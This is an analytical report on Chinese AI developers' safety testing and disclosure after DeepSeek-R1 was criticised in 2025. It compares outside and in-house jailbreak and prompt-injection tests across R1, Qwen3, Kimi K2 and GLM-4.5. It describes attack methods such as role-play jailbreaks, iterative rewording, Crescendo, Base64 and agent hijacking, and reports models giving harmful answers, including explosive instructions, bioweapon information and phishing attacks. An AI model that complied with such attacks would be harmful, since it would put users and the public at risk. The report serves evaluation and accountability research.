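# Changes in Chinese AI developers' safety practice after the criticism of DeepSeek-R1, 2025–2026

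## DeepSeek-R1 and the criticism of early 2025

DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, a large language model that writes out a long chain of working before it answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek released it on 20 January 2025 and let anyone download it for free. It performed about as well as o1, OpenAI's leading reasoning model at the time, on tests of mathematics and programming. Within two weeks, security companies and university researchers had found that they could easily get it to give harmful answers. The paper DeepSeek published with the model contained no safety tests.

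This raises two questions about Chinese AI developers over the following two years. Did they change how they test, safeguard and document their models, and was foreign criticism the reason? The second question is much harder to answer. A company may start publishing safety results because foreigners complained, because its own government or customers wanted them, or because a competitor had done so, and the published results look the same in every case.

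Four developers matter most. DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, grew out of a hedge fund. Moonshot AI is a Beijing start-up that makes the Kimi models. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), also in Beijing, came out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models. The Qwen team belongs to Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing company.

### Open weights, safeguards and attacks

All four release open-weight models, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. This changes what a developer can do about misuse. A model-level safeguard is a tendency to refuse harmful requests that the developer trains into the model. A service-level safeguard is a filter or review step that the developer runs around the model on its own website or API (the interface through which other companies' software uses the model). People who download the weights get only the model-level safeguards.

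Even trained refusals are fragile once a model's weights are public, because users can retrain the model to drop them. *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation FAR.AI, called R1's guardrails "illusory and easily removed". It said the same of other open-weight models and of closed models that customers are allowed to retrain, namely OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. Developers of open-weight models therefore cannot promise that refusals will survive a determined user. They do control how a model behaves before anyone modifies it, and most of the tests of R1 measured that behaviour.

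Testers usually attack a model with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make it answer a request it would otherwise refuse. A simple jailbreak might ask the model to play a villain who has no rules. The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted. This rate depends heavily on how hard the attacker tries. The same model can have very different rates depending on whether testers make one plain request per topic or use an algorithm that keeps rewording the request until the model complies.

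Agent hijacking is a different kind of attack, in which the user is the victim. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools, such as reading a mailbox or browsing the web. The attacker plants instructions in an email, document or web page, and the agent follows them when it reads the text. Prompt injection is a wider term for any inserted text that overrides the instructions a model is supposed to follow.

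Developers describe their models in two kinds of documents. A technical report mostly covers how the developer trained the model and how capable it is, while a system card covers the risks, safety tests and safeguards. DeepSeek published a technical report for R1, whereas OpenAI published system cards for o1 and for o3-mini, the smaller reasoning model that became the usual comparison for R1.

### What DeepSeek disclosed in January 2025

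That report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), came out with the model. DeepSeek replaced it with a longer version a year later and published safety tests of R1 in September 2025, so the original text is the baseline to use.

*DeepSeek-R1* describes four stages of training. In the first, DeepSeek trained the base version of V3, its general-purpose model, on a few thousand worked examples. The second stage used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers to a problem and is rewarded for the good ones. The problems covered mathematics, coding, science and logic. In the third stage, DeepSeek trained the model on about 800,000 more examples. About 600,000 were reasoning problems, and the rest were tasks like writing, translation and factual questions.

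Safety comes up only in the fourth stage, a second round of reinforcement learning meant to make the model helpful and harmless. DeepSeek used reward models, separate models that score answers roughly as people would. They scored only the final summary for helpfulness, but scored the whole response, including the reasoning, for harmlessness, to catch "any potential risks, biases, or harmful content". DeepSeek described this in part of one paragraph and did not say what it counted as harmful, how many harmful prompts it used in training or how well the training worked.

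The main results cover twenty benchmarks, from olympiad mathematics to software repair, and none of them measures harmful answers. The plans for future work include function calling, mixed languages and software engineering, but not safety.

The safety training did visibly affect one score. On a set of short factual questions in Chinese, R1 got 63.7% right against 68.0% for V3. DeepSeek attributed this mainly to R1's refusing some questions after what it called "safety RL", and wrote that R1 could have scored over 70% without that training. It did not say which questions R1 refused. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) studied R1's refusals on topics that are politically sensitive in China, and some of the lost points plausibly came from such refusals. DeepSeek had thus given R1 some safety training, but it measured only the loss in accuracy and not the benefit.

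DeepSeek also released six smaller "distilled" versions of R1, made by training existing Qwen and Meta Llama models on the same 800,000 examples. They went through no reinforcement learning, so they never had the harmlessness stage. DeepSeek said this was because it only wanted to show that distillation works. But these are the versions that people without a data centre can run, and at least one of the early safety tests used a distilled model for that reason.

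### The outside tests

The first criticism came from security companies. Fortune (2025) reported on 29 January that Kela, a firm that tracks cybercrime, had jailbroken R1 "across a wide range of scenarios", including ransomware and instructions for making toxins and explosives. One of its methods was the "Evil Jailbreak", which tells the model to answer as an evil assistant.

The most widely quoted test came out two days later, on Friday 31 January, as Fortune reported. Researchers at Robust Intelligence, a security company that Cisco had bought, and the University of Pennsylvania drew 50 prompts at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful behaviours in seven categories such as cybercrime and misinformation. An algorithm searched for a jailbreak for each prompt and found one for all 50, an attack success rate of 100%. The team checked the successes partly by machine and partly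 by hand. The test cost less than $50.

SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* reports that the attacks succeeded against o1 in 26% of cases and against the remaining models in 36% to 96%. The 96% was for Llama 3.1, Meta's open-weight model, as Gizmodo's *DeepSeek Gets an ‘F’ in Safety From Researchers* noted. On 50 prompts, 96% is 48, so R1 did worse than the best-known American open-weight model by two prompts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap between R1 and o1 is far too large for chance. Cisco's test therefore supports the conclusion that R1 had almost no resistance to a persistent automated attacker, but at least one American open-weight model was similarly weak, so the headlines made R1 look more exceptional than the test showed.

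Cisco also suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". The test could not show this because it did not compare R1 with the model DeepSeek had built it from. Cisco also sells a product that protects AI applications, and it advised companies in its article to use third-party guardrails. This commercial interest is a reason to be careful with Cisco's explanation, though not to doubt the 50 results.

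A Spanish test produced a much lower rate of unsafe answers. *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 1,260 unsafe prompts that the team's software had generated in November 2024, three for every combination of 14 topics, six writing styles and five kinds of persuasion. R1 gave 151 unsafe answers (12%) and o3-mini gave 15 (1.2%). The prompts used slang, technical language or role-play, but no algorithm kept rewording them until the model complied. This is probably the main reason R1's rate was 12% and not 100%.

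The comparison with o3-mini was uneven. The team ran the 70-billion-parameter distilled version of R1 on its own server without a filter, but used o3-mini through OpenAI's API. There, what seems to have been a service-level filter blocked 565 of the 1,260 prompts before they reached the model, and the team counted each of those as safe. Of the 695 prompts that got through, 15 (about 2%) led to unsafe answers. The results don't show how o3-mini would have handled the other 565 without the filter. The test compared a protected service with an unfiltered model that had also skipped the harmlessness training. This is a realistic comparison of the products the public gets, but it favors OpenAI as a measure of how well each company had trained its model to refuse.

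In February, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest of the early tests for *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*. The team, from the University of California's Santa Cruz and Berkeley campuses and Cisco, tested the full R1 alongside V3, Llama 3.3 and o3-mini.

| Test by Zhou and colleagues | Prompts | Score | R1 | V3 | Llama 3.3 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests of many kinds | 5,694 | safe answers | 51.6% | 38.8% | 52.9% | 70.1% |
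| Requests for help with cyberattacks | 377 | safe answers | 7.4% | 14.6% | 27.1% | 80.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 810 | attack success | 84.2% | 92.1% | 87.4% | 77.1% |
| Prompt injection | 251 | attack success | 40.2% | 34.3% | 25.1% | 15.5% |

R1 had the lowest jailbreak success rate of the open-weight models, and o3-mini's rate was not much lower. R1 also gave more safe answers than V3 on the broad set of harmful requests. These results are evidence against the idea that reasoning training simply eroded R1's safety, and they suggest that the fourth training stage had some effect. On cyberattacks, however, R1 answered safely about one time in fourteen, half as often as V3. In a separate exercise where each model was asked to phish a victim over several messages, R1 attacked in every conversation and o3-mini in 5%.

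Cisco's guess about distillation had more support. The Llama 3.3 model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 was less safe than the original on all the harmful-request tests, and jailbreaks worked on it slightly more often.

The injection scores are relevant to agent hijacking, although the test used text prompts rather than a working agent. All four models did poorly when the hostile instruction was in material they were reading, as it is in hijacking. These attacks succeeded 61% of the time against R1, 62% against V3, 58% against Llama 3.3 and 44% against o3-mini.

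Zhou and colleagues found two problems that come with reasoning. R1's visible reasoning was somewhat less safe than its final answers, since the model sometimes laid out a method for doing harm before refusing. And when both R1 and V3 answered a harmful question, R1's answer tended to be more useful to the person asking. The researchers concluded that R1 needed more safety training, and called for training that would make models reason explicitly about whether a request is safe.

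Not all the criticism was this careful, and some of it became less accurate as others repeated it. Enkrypt AI's *DeepSeek Safety Report* (2025), from a company that sells AI security, reported that R1 was 11 times more likely than o1 to produce harmful output. TechRadar's *Experts warn DeepSeek is 11 times more dangerous than other AI chatbots* turned this into a claim that cybercriminals were 11 times more likely to exploit R1 than other models. *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, repeated the claim about cybercriminals and added that GPT-4o had blocked 86% of the prompts in Cisco's test. The 86% figure cannot be right, because it would put GPT-4o's attack success rate at 14%, well below the 26% of o1, the best model in the test. It appears to be an attack success rate misreported as a block rate. Readers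 in Washington could easily have concluded that American models were mostly secure against jailbreaks, which was not true in early 2025.

### Criticism from inside China

Researchers at China Unicom, a state-owned telecommunications company, also tested R1 in *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025). Their benchmark, CHiSafetyBench, follows a Chinese government standard on the basic safety requirements for generative AI services. It covers discrimination, "violation of values", commercial violations, infringement of people's rights, and the security needs of particular services. These categories only partly overlap with what Cisco tested. One sample question concerns sovereignty over Ren'ai Reef, a disputed feature in the South China Sea, so an answer can be unsafe by this standard because it takes the wrong political position.

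The first half of the benchmark tests whether a model can identify risky content in multiple-choice questions. R1 got 71.4% right, compared with 84.2% for V3 and 91.1% for the best model tested, Alibaba's older Qwen1.5-72B. The second half measures how often a model declines to answer risky questions. R1 refused 67.6% of them, more than V3 (59.8%) but less than the best Qwen1.5 model (77.7%) and ChatGLM3-6B, a small older model from Z.ai (73.4%). R1 was weakest on discrimination, where it refused only 32% of questions. Its higher refusal rate than V3's is consistent with Zhou and colleagues' finding in English that R1 refused more often than its predecessor, but still not often enough.

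Zhang and colleagues also reported that none of R1's answers to the risky questions was harmful. Their method helps explain the difference from Cisco's 100%. The China Unicom team used no jailbreak algorithm and scored refusal and harm separately, so a model could fail to refuse and still say nothing harmful. Even so, the zero seems inconsistent with one of the paper's own examples, in which R1 suggests ways of bringing about age discrimination through culture. The team warned of possible bias in its choice of questions and criteria.

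The study opens with Cisco's result and cites Enkrypt AI and the Spanish team, so the foreign tests had reached Chinese researchers and given them a reason to run their own. But the study used Beijing's standard. A Chinese developer that set out to improve its refusals after early 2025 had critics at home to satisfy, who had their own standard, so later improvement is not by itself evidence that foreign pressure worked.

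### Biological weapons and government bans

The most serious accusation came from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, the American competitor that makes the Claude models, in an interview published by *ChinaTalk* on 5 February (Schneider, 2025). Anthropic tests whether models will produce information about biological weapons that is not on Google or easy to find in textbooks. Amodei said DeepSeek's model had done worse than basically any other that Anthropic had tested, with "absolutely no blocks whatsoever against generating this information".

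Amodei added a qualification that many retellings left out: "I don't think today's models are literally dangerous in this way." Amodei thought that models might become dangerous in this way later in 2025 or perhaps in 2026. The interview was largely about R1, but Amodei did not name the version tested and gave no scores or details of the test. In the same interview, Amodei argued for tighter controls on selling chips to China, a policy in which Anthropic had an obvious interest. The allegation was serious and came from someone in a position to know, but outsiders could not check it. Amodei advised DeepSeek to take the risks of AI seriously and hoped it would copy Anthropic's safety methods.

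Governments also acted against DeepSeek, but mostly over data handling and national security rather than what the model would refuse. According to CSIS, Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea blocked DeepSeek's app or banned it from government devices because of how it handled data. DeepSeek's privacy policy says the company keeps users' data in China, under Chinese law, and TechRadar reported a breach that exposed over a million records. NASA and the US Navy told their staff not to use DeepSeek for national security reasons. According to a SecurityWeek headline, the governor of Texas banned it from government devices together with RedNote, a Chinese social media app, which suggests that refusals were not the issue there either.

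The objection about data would have stood even if DeepSeek had trained R1 to refuse every harmful request. It also concerned DeepSeek's own service, not the downloaded weights, which a company can run on its own computers without sending its users' data to DeepSeek. The bans were foreign pressure, but they gave DeepSeek little reason to work on refusals or publish safety tests. CSIS proposed that governments prohibit models that fail to take safety into account, which would have given DeepSeek such a reason.

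### Four demands

The criticism of DeepSeek's model, as distinct from its handling of data, can be summarized as four things a developer could do, though nobody gave DeepSeek such a list.

A developer could publish safety tests. A safety disclosure is any public statement by a developer about the safety of a named model, and a safety result is a disclosure that gives test scores. The R1 paper's few sentences on harmlessness training were a disclosure, but the paper contained no safety results. The demand for published tests is the easiest to meet, since a developer can release a table of scores without changing the model.

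A developer could strengthen its models' refusals. Zhou and colleagues explicitly asked for this, and the China Unicom scores also suggest a need for it. Evidence of stronger refusals has to come from later models, preferably from outsiders' tests of the downloadable weights, because a filter on the developer's website may reduce the harmful answers its customers see without making the weights any safer.

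A third step was to adopt a risk framework, a written policy on which dangers the developer tests for and what results would delay or stop a release. Such policies often include red lines, levels of risk that the developer commits not to exceed. This step is less closely linked to the criticism of R1. Amodei described Anthropic's own framework, which requires stronger security as models become more capable, and noted that companies had adopted such policies without being legally required to, but he did not ask DeepSeek to write one. The idea was also not new in China, where several firms had signed safety pledges in 2024.

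A developer could also let outsiders test its models before release. The Spanish team had early access to o3-mini through OpenAI's programme for safety testers. CSIS held up OpenAI and Anthropic as examples because they had worked with the US AI Safety Institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later in 2025, and its British counterpart, now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Because R1's weights were open, anyone could test it from the day it came out, and many did, without asking DeepSeek. But they could not test it before release, when a bad result might still have changed the model, or examine the filters that DeepSeek used on its own service.

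## Safety tests reported with Qwen3, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, April to August 2025

Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai each released a large open-weight model between late April and late July 2025, three to six months after the first tests of R1. That was enough time to run a safety test and publish the scores, but probably not to redesign a model's training. DeepSeek's R1 paper is the wrong baseline for these companies because Alibaba and Z.ai had already published safety scores in 2024. A safety table in their 2025 reports would therefore not by itself be a change.

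### Qwen3

The Qwen team released Qwen3, a family of eight models, at the end of April and published the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) in May. The report's main text mentions safety once, in the description of the training data. The team labelled over 30 trillion tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads) for educational value, field, domain and safety, and used the labels to filter and mix the data. The team did not say what it counted as unsafe or how much data it removed.

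Filtering can keep some dangerous material out of a model, but developers mostly teach refusals later, when they train the model to answer users. The largest Qwen3 models went through four stages of this later training. The first two taught reasoning, the third taught the model to answer with or without it, and the fourth was reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task. The team's listed aims for the fourth stage were following instructions, keeping to formats, matching people's preferences, using tools, and handling specialised tasks such as answering from retrieved documents. Under preferences, the team named helpfulness, engagement and style, but not harmlessness. Some of the rewards came from a model trained on human preference data. The people who supplied those preferences may well have marked down harmful answers, but the team did not mention this.

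The six smaller models were trained mainly to imitate the larger ones and may have learned refusals from them. The team published no test of this, although Zhou and colleagues had found in February that a distilled version of R1 was less safe than the original.

The flagship's results cover 23 benchmarks, five of them under the heading "alignment". AI safety researchers use that word for making a model's goals match what people intend, but these five tests measure only how exactly the model follows instructions and how well it converses and writes. The team also built four tests of its own, one of which checks whether a piece of creative writing is the requested length. None of the tests covers harmful answers or jailbreaks.

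Alibaba disclosed less about safety with Qwen3 than with its earlier models, just after R1's missing safety tests had been in the news. Its Qwen2 report of July 2024 included a small multilingual test of harmful answers about illegal acts, fraud, pornography and privacy, with GPT-4 and the French open-weight model Mixtral for comparison. Its Qwen2.5 report of December 2024 listed harmlessness among the criteria for rewarding answers. The Qwen3 report has neither, though Alibaba later released Qwen3Guard, a separate filter model.

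None of this means that Qwen3 itself was less safe. Some of the best evidence about its safety came from a competitor, Moonshot, which included Qwen3 in its own tests.

### Kimi K2

Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July. The model has about a trillion parameters, and Moonshot designed it mainly for agents that write code and use tools. The Kimi team's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), has about two pages on safety out of 32. Moonshot revised the report in February 2026, and the figures below are from that version.

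K2's safety training started with human-written prompts about common risks such as violence, fraud and discrimination. An attack model turned each prompt into a jailbreak, for example by framing it as a role-play, a story or an academic discussion. The target model answered, and a judge model used a scoring guide for that kind of task to decide whether the jailbreak had worked. The attack model then tried again. Moonshot described this alongside its other reinforcement learning tasks, so K2 presumably earned a reward whenever an attack failed. Moonshot gave much more detail than DeepSeek, which covered R1's safety training in part of a paragraph, but it did not say how many prompts it used or how much the training helped.

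In another part of its training, K2 compared its own answers against written criteria. Moonshot named safety as one aim of this method, but none of the general criteria it published is about harm. They cover clarity, natural conversation and a neutral tone, and include a ban on opening with praise for the user.

For the safety evaluation, Moonshot compared K2 with DeepSeek's V3 and R1 and with the largest Qwen3 model. It used Promptfoo, an open-source tool that generates hostile prompts and analyses the answers. The prompts covered 47 topics in five categories. "Harmful" includes hate speech, insults and self-harm, while "criminal" ranges from copyright violations to chemical and biological weapons. "Privacy" covers exposing personal data. "Security" includes malicious code, attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions, and prompts from HarmBench, the collection that Cisco had used against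 R1. "Misinformation" is a loose category that also includes political opinions and endorsing a competitor's products, so a failure there can be fairly trivial.

The results cover five ways of putting each request:

- Basic: the prompt has no added disguise.
- Base64: the prompt is in a standard code that turns text into strings of letters, digits and symbols.
- Prompt injection: the prompt includes an injected instruction.
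- Iterative jailbreak: an algorithm keeps rewording the prompt in response to the model's answers.
- Crescendo: the conversation starts innocently and works up to the harmful request over several messages.

Moonshot generated three prompts per topic for each attack, or six where the tool worked in both English and Chinese. People also reviewed the results over several rounds, and the same reviewer handled every case in a test set to keep the standard consistent. Moonshot acknowledged that some subjectivity remained, but did not say whether the reviewers knew which model had written an answer.

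The scores are passing rates. A pass means that the attack failed, so a passing rate is roughly 100% minus the attack success rate. These are the results for the criminal category:

| Attack, criminal topics | Kimi K2 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 100% | 99.6% | 95.5% | 99.2% |
| Base64 | 97.0% | 89.4% | 84.8% | 98.5% |
| Prompt injection | 75.8% | 91.7% | 69.7% | 98.5% |
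| Iterative jailbreak | 57.6% | 21.2% | 25.8% | 53.0% |
| Crescendo | 56.1% | 31.8% | 42.4% | 59.1% |

The iterative jailbreak category has 11 topics, and the percentages exactly fit a total of 66 prompts, or six per topic. On that count, K2 passed 38 and failed 28, while Qwen3 passed 35, R1 passed 17 and V3 passed 14. The gap of three prompts between K2 and Qwen3 could easily be chance, but the gap of 21 between K2 and R1 is too large for that. An attacker who kept rewording criminal requests got through to R1 about three times in four and to K2 about two times in five, so K2 was clearly better but still far from safe against a persistent attacker.

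R1 passed 95.5% of the basic criminal prompts, but only about half of its answers had been safe in the broad test by Zhou and colleagues. Comparisons between models within one test are therefore more reliable than the scores themselves.

K2 did not lead in every category, as the passing rates for iterative jailbreaks show:

| Category, iterative jailbreak | Kimi K2 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 |
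|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 92.2% | 66.7% | 72.6% | 74.5% |
| Criminal | 57.6% | 21.2% | 25.8% | 53.0% |
| Misinformation | 64.0% | 54.0% | 84.1% | 69.8% |
| Privacy | 76.7% | 100% | 93.3% | 96.7% |
| Security | 43.9% | 61.0% | 43.9% | 78.0% |

K2's uneven results may reflect its training. Moonshot had trained it against a model that kept inventing new jailbreaks on subjects like violence and fraud. Against this kind of attack, K2 did best on harmful and criminal topics and much less well on privacy and security. Moonshot wrote that it had not optimised K2 for particular test scenarios, but the training could still have resembled some parts of the test more than others.

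A plain average over all 25 combinations of category and attack, which Moonshot did not publish, gives Qwen3 89%, K2 84%, and V3 and R1 81% each. This average is only a rough guide because it counts insults as heavily as weapons. But it suggests that Qwen3 was the most robust of the four, even though its own report contains no safety results.

Some passes may also be weak evidence of a model's safety. Moonshot noted that a hostile prompt can lose its original meaning after several rounds of rewording, and the answer then can't be used to judge the model's safeguards. The same could be true of coded prompts if a model cannot decode them properly.

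Two of Moonshot's choices made its safety evaluation less informative. It compared K2 with Claude, GPT-4.1 and Gemini as well as Chinese models on coding and mathematics, but included no American model in its safety tables. It also tested K2 mainly as a chatbot, although it advertised the model for tool use. Moonshot said that Promptfoo's tests of tool misuse are better suited to agents and may have limited relevance to a plain language model. The report does not test agent hijacking with working tools, though hijacking is a much more serious problem for a model that reads email and runs code than for one that only talks.

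Even so, the red-team comparison was new for Moonshot. The company's report on its previous main model, Kimi k1.5, came out in the same week as R1 and gave no safety scores. Six months later, the Kimi K2 report gave enough detail about the model's failures for readers to count them.

### SplxAI's test of Kimi K2

A far worse assessment appeared on 17 July, days after K2's release, in SplxAI's *We Broke Kimi K2, the New Open Model, in Minutes* (2025). SplxAI, which sells security testing and protection for AI systems, attacked K2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in three settings. One had no system prompt, the standing instructions that a business puts before every conversation with its chatbot. Another had ordinary instructions of the kind a software company might write. The third had a "hardened" prompt from SplxAI's own product, which rewrites the instructions in response to earlier failures.

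| System prompt | Security: K2 | Security: Claude | Safety: K2 | Safety: Claude | Business alignment: K2 | Business alignment: Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.55% | 34.63% | 4.47% | 39.72% | 0% | 0% |
| Basic | 44.56% | 67.98% | 65.08% | 99.20% | 72.52% | 93.81% |
| Hardened | 59.52% | 83.69% | 82.70% | 98.77% | 86.39% | 92.97% |

SplxAI quoted answers that K2 gave without a system prompt, including instructions for making an explosive, a string of insults, and advice to ask about a user's sexual orientation without commenting on the instruction to do so.

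Kimi K2 passed 100% of basic criminal prompts in Moonshot's tests but scored 4.47% for safety in SplxAI's. Even its worst result in Moonshot's tables, 43.9%, is far above SplxAI's 1.55%. There are several possible reasons for the gap, and SplxAI published too little to show which ones apply. It did not say how many attacks it ran, what they were or how it graded the answers.

The attacks may have been harder. Moonshot's results include many plain requests, which most models refuse, while a security company may use only methods it already knows are effective. Claude's scores of 35% and 40% without a system prompt suggest that the attacks were severe or the grading was strict.

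The way testers count attempts can matter just as much. Suppose a model resists 90% of individual attempts, so it scores 90% when each attempt is counted separately. If the tester instead makes 20 independent attempts at each goal and gives credit only when all of them fail, the same model scores about 12% (0.9²⁰). Both figures are correct, but only the second measures how well the model resists an attacker who keeps trying.

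The system prompt also affects what the test measures. Both models scored zero for business alignment without a system prompt. This is unsurprising if the category measures whether a chatbot keeps to its assigned task, because the models had not been given a task. Some of the security tests may have had a similar problem.

Both testers also had an interest in the result. Moonshot wanted K2 to look good, and SplxAI could advertise its product with a score that rose from 1.55% to 59.52% with the product's help. At least one of SplxAI's main claims was wrong by its own figures. It wrote that Claude without a system prompt had outperformed K2's hardened safety baseline, but Claude scored 39.72% for safety in that setting and hardened K2 scored 82.70%.

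The comparison between Claude and K2 is more useful than their absolute scores, provided that both faced the same attacks. Claude did better than K2 on security and safety in every setting, often by a wide margin. Moonshot's report has no such comparison with an American model. In both tests, K2 often failed under attack, and security was a weak area.

A system prompt with ordinary instructions raised K2's safety score from 4% to 65%, and a business that builds a product on K2 can easily add one. But a system prompt is not part of the weights, so someone who downloads an open-weight model such as K2 to misuse it can leave the prompt out. The low scores recorded without the prompt are the relevant ones for that user.

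### GLM-4.5

Z.ai released GLM-4.5 at the end of July, and the GLM-4.5 team's technical report, *GLM-4.5* (2025), followed in August. The report has one paragraph and one table on safety tests, and briefly mentions safety in its description of training.

In one stage of reinforcement learning, Z.ai trained GLM-4.5 on about 5,000 prompts of many kinds. People compared the model's answers on qualities such as instruction following, safety and factual correctness, and Z.ai trained a reward model on their preferences. Unsafe answers should therefore have received less reward, but Z.ai did not say how much weight safety had or how many of the prompts were dangerous. It gave more detail about a separate stage for what it called pathological behaviours, such as mixing languages, repetition and formatting mistakes.

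For its safety test, Z.ai used SafetyBench, a set of 11,435 multiple-choice questions in English and Chinese. It published scores for seven models, including these five:

| SafetyBench category | GLM-4.5 | Kimi K2 | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics and morality | 94.3 | 93.0 | 92.0 | 92.3 | 87.0 |
| Illegal activities | 91.0 | 93.3 | 94.3 | 90.7 | 81.7 |
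| Mental health | 94.7 | 95.0 | 95.3 | 95.0 | 86.7 |
| Offensiveness | 83.0 | 90.3 | 85.3 | 84.7 | 77.7 |
| Physical health | 96.7 | 97.3 | 95.7 | 95.7 | 92.0 |
| Privacy and property | 92.0 | 93.0 | 91.3 | 91.0 | 85.7 |
| Unfairness and bias | 77.4 | 71.3 | 74.0 | 72.3 | 73.7 |
| Average | 89.9 | 90.5 | 89.7 | 88.8 | 83.5 |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 90.5 and the smaller GLM-4.5-Air 87.8. Z.ai concluded that GLM-4.5 was competitive with other leading models, and singled out unfairness and bias as the area to improve. That category was GLM-4.5's lowest score, but only Gemini did better in it. The models other than R1 had averages within three points of each other, so the benchmark does little to distinguish them.

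### What multiple-choice tests leave out

Each question in *SafetyBench* (2023) has a single correct answer, so a computer can mark thousands of them quickly. A question might, for instance, describe a medical emergency and ask which of four responses is safe. This tests whether a model can recognise the safe option, but not whether it will refuse when a user asks for something dangerous, which the user may disguise. A model can correctly answer that building a bomb is illegal and still explain how to build one.

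Z.ai wrote that GLM-4.5 "performs well in preventing responses related to Illegal Activities", but the model's 91% score for that category is the share of questions it answered correctly. The test included no requests for help with crimes, so the score does not measure how well the model prevents harmful responses.

The benchmark has some value, because a model that cannot tell safe from unsafe behaviour is unlikely to refuse the right requests. *SafetyBench* also reported evidence that scores on it correlate with the safety of what models write. But a correlation across many models is weak evidence of how safe one particular model is, or which of two models with similar scores is safer. In the China Unicom study of early 2025, DeepSeek-V3 recognised risky content more often than DeepSeek-R1 but refused risky questions less often.

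Kimi K2 scored 93.3% on illegal activities in Z.ai's SafetyBench table, higher than Z.ai's own GLM-4.5. In Moonshot's tests, K2 failed 28 of 66 criminal prompts under the iterative jailbreak. The two results are compatible because SafetyBench does not include repeated attacks.

*When Choices Become Risks* (2026) cites research showing that the position and labelling of multiple-choice options can affect a model's choice, and that models can behave differently when picking an answer than when writing one freely. The paper treats multiple-choice benchmarks mainly as tests of safety knowledge and judgement. That description fits what Z.ai measured with SafetyBench, so the scores do not show how strong GLM-4.5's refusals were.

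Z.ai's June 2024 report on GLM-4 already had a safety section with SafetyBench scores. It also described a red team that looked for questions likely to produce unsafe answers, so that the company could use corrected answers in further training. The GLM-4.5 report also gave SafetyBench scores but did not mention a red team.

Moonshot was therefore the only one of the three companies to include in its report a kind of safety evidence it had not published before R1. By August 2025, Moonshot and Z.ai had also published safety scores for versions of R1, before DeepSeek had published any of its own.

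## DeepSeek's safety report in Nature, September 2025

DeepSeek published its first safety results for R1 on 17 September 2025, eight months after it released the model. They appeared in *Nature* with a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (DeepSeek-AI Team, 2025). The safety report, which fills about eleven pages of the paper's supplement, describes the filter on DeepSeek's own service and gives test scores for R1 with and without it.

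DeepSeek tested the version of R1 it released in January. The scores in mathematics and on Chinese factual questions are the same as in the original paper, and the tables don't include the updated R1 released in May. The safety report is therefore evidence that DeepSeek changed what it disclosed, but not that it made the model safer.

### How peer review led to the safety report

DeepSeek submitted the paper to Nature in February 2025, within weeks of the first outside tests. Before publication, independent expert referees review a paper and its authors must respond to their comments. According to *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a Nature news story reprinted in Scientific American, R1 was probably the first major language model to go through this process. In response to the referees, DeepSeek cut down on language that made the model sound human and added details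 about the training data and safety.

The dates fit this account. DeepSeek took four of its six sets of public benchmark scores from HELM, a Stanford University leaderboard, as it stood in April 2025, so it must have written at least that part of the safety report after submitting the paper. Other parts may be older. DeepSeek wrote that it had built its in-house test set "to monitor the overall safety level of the model", which suggests that it used the set internally, though it did not say since when. In that case DeepSeek was already running safety tests, and the referees got it to publish them.

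DeepSeek's correspondence with the referees is public, probably because the company agreed to publish it. Nature has let authors publish their referees' reports and their own replies since 2020, but made this automatic only for papers submitted from 16 June 2025 (Nature, 2025).

In its correspondence with the referees, DeepSeek also denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. Press reports in January had suggested that OpenAI researchers believed DeepSeek had trained R1 on those models' output. DeepSeek acknowledged that R1's base model had learned from web pages, some of which contain text written by AI. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that the rebuttal was as convincing as any publication could offer. Lewis Tunstall, one of the referees, could not be completely sure, but thought other laboratories' attempts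 to reproduce R1 showed that DeepSeek's method could work without OpenAI's data.

Tunstall works at Hugging Face, the company whose website hosts most open-weight models, and called the review "a very welcome precedent". Tunstall said that without a norm of sharing such information publicly, it is very hard to judge whether AI systems pose risks. Another referee, Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, said in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models doesn’t provide all the answers* that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand", so that others could check and improve its methods.

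Nature's editorial *Bring us your LLMs* (2025) asked for more papers like DeepSeek's. It argued that peer review is good for AI models and praised DeepSeek, according to a South China Morning Post report, *DeepSeek sets example for AI firms to have work peer reviewed by major journals* (2025). In the same report, Zhu Xiaohu, the founder of the Center for Safe AGI in Shanghai, predicted that DeepSeek's paper would become a template for other Chinese companies. Fang Liang, another expert, was more cautious. According to tech360.tv, Fang thought the recognition might make Chinese companies more open about safety, as long as they wanted to publish in leading journals.

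Fang's condition matters for assessing foreign influence. At least two of the referees worked for American institutions, so foreign experts did affect what DeepSeek published. But unlike Cisco, they could offer DeepSeek a place in one of the world's most prestigious journals. News of the publication trended on Chinese social media, where users celebrated DeepSeek as the first company to get a large language model through peer review.

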